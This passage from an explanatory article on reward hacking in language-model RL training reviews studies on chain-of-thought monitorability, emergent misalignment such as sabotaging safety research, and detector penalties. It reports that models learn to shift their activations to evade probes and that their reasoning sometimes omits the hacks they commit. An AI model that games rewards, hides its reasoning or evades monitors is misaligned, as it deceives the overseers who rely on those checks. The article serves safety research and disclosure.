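The models that hacked with faithful reasoning were also misaligned about three times as often as those that hacked silently, on tests unrelated to the coding task. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons openly about cheating may generalize more from it, while a silent one may have memorized a trick. If so, keeping the reasoning readable could produce a worse model that is easier to catch. In the earlier study, Golechha and colleagues raised the possibility that misalignment is just harder to detect in models that don't write openly about their goals.

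The researchers call these results preliminary. The environments had only three hacks, all easy, and the largest model in the follow-up had 32 billion parameters. Leading developers may have removed hacks this easy from their environments, and their models may reason more faithfully to begin with. The researchers also don't know whether those developers use a KL penalty.

Leaving out the KL penalty doesn't guarantee informative reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models without a KL term on rewards that contradicted the instructions. Averaged over three tasks, the models hacked in 87% of responses, but a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. One task set a word limit and rewarded the model for exceeding it. Some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote three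 times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt gave another model the first run's responses and scores and had it infer what the reward favored. They then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts. The monitor's detection rate rose to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. Overseers therefore have good reason to stop and investigate when a model's reasoning mentions a hack, though the absence of any mention is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

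### Misalignment can start before hacking is common

The point at which training stops may affect a model's behavior elsewhere as well as the quality of its work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in some of the company's real coding environments, which had known flaws. Models that learned to exploit these flaws also became misaligned in other settings, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Their misalignment scores rose around the point where successful hacks passed 2% of episodes.

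Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found similar timing with Llama 3.3 70B, trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. But Golechha and colleagues saw this effect mainly on two of their misalignment tests, and hardly at all in the largest of their four models.

A hacking rate of 2% is easy to miss. Someone who reads 50 random responses has a 36% chance of seeing no hacks, and would need to read about 150 to bring that chance below 5%. The rate can then grow quickly. In Prime Intellect's story-writing experiment, a rewarded word spread from 1.56% of stories to half of them in 18 steps, so a team that saved a checkpoint every 20 steps could have saved none during the rise. Earlier runs don't reliably show when hacking will start, because Deng and colleagues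 found that the same starting model begins hacking at very different times under different training recipes.

If a team first notices hacking when it appears in 30% of responses and stops training there, the model may already be misaligned. The team would then need a checkpoint from before hacking increased. To find one, it could run its hack detector on saved responses from earlier steps, then test the chosen checkpoint directly for misalignment. The team can do this only if it has kept both the responses and the checkpoints.

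Another approach is to accept some hacking but weaken its link to misalignment. Jose and Stastny used a method called *inoculation prompting*, in which some training prompts said that hacking was acceptable in this setting. These models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

### Penalizing or filtering flagged responses

A team that can detect hacking can subtract reward from flagged responses or drop them from training, without having to limit drift in general or end the run. Either use of the detector makes it part of training, which can reduce its accuracy.

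In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both with ten random seeds per setting. In their main environment, Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its code. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 was on throughout, and all ten runs without a detector learned to hack.

The accuracy a detector needs depends on how much reward honest attempts earn. In this environment, a successful hack earned 3.5 points and a flagged response lost 3. If a detector is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to rise rapidly. They earned 3 points for success and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the same detector would wrongly flag 10% of them, so they would average 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25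 points, more than hacking.

By the same calculation, hacking yields more reward once the detector's accuracy falls below about 83%. If the model could solve only 20% of problems, the break-even accuracy would be 90%. Easier problems seem to make hacking less likely, since without a detector the model learned to hack in only 60% of runs on an easier set.

Real detectors did worse than simulated ones with similar or lower accuracy, because their errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. The real detectors were an AI judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With an ordinary penalty based on either one, the policy still learned to hack in most runs.

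Dropping a flagged response gives the model less information about what triggers the detector than penalizing the response does. With the probe, penalties led the model to shift its activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Dropping flagged responses prevented this, but it did not stop the kinds of hacking that the probe had missed from the start. With the AI judge, dropping responses had no advantage over penalizing them. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also encouraged evasion. With a double-strength penalty proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

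Training against a detector can also make other detectors less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. This is a problem for a team that plans to train against one judge and use another to decide when to stop. The researchers found more capable judges harder to fool, although all the judges had performed about equally well before training.

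Using a stronger judge, flagging more responses and including easier prompts helped in two other environments. In medical chat, these changes reduced agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the flaw and did not hurt performance. In biography writing, they stopped the model from inventing facts to appear detailed. A probe with similar improvements worked about as well in medical chat but reduced invented facts only slightly.

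Wu and Tang also penalize hacking by lowering a response's advantage when the model's activations line up with a direction associated with shortcuts. This suppressed hacking more reliably than altering the activations during generation, but Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a policy might learn to evade the penalty in a longer training run.

A detector that checks a plain fact is much harder for a model to learn to evade. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, hacking always required changing the problem or its test, so comparing files could catch it. A successful response earned 1 point, and the researchers deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 for a hack. With this penalty, hacking fell below 20% while true reward kept improving. Prompts that forbade tampering also reduced hacking but badly hurt task performance. Removing the hacked examples before the imitation stage worked best, and it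 requires checking every solution, but only once. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true reward reached about 0.78.

Few tasks leave such clear evidence of cheating. If a team's only good detector is a judge or a probe, the team should probably keep it out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop training and which environments to repair.

### What developers should disclose

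A published β is not enough on its own, because incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public training libraries, according to Shah and colleagues. UK AISI's researchers say that companies that claim not to train on the chain of thought should report any implicit rewards on it, including a KL penalty. On-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own responses to match another model's token probabilities, can have a similar effect.

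To judge how a developer limited overoptimization, outsiders would need to know:

- which model served as the reference, and whether the developer had checked its training data for hacks;
- the value of β throughout the run, including zero, along with the estimator and where the code applied it;
- whether the penalty covered the reasoning, the final output or both, and what else put pressure on the reasoning;
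- the clipping range and the number of gradient steps per batch;
- when the developer reset the reference and why, with the divergence from the original model plotted over the whole run;
- the stopping rule, including the signal, the threshold, whether that signal or a similar one also influenced the reward, and how often the released checkpoint hacked;
- who could stop the run, and whether that person also answered for its schedule or its benchmark scores.
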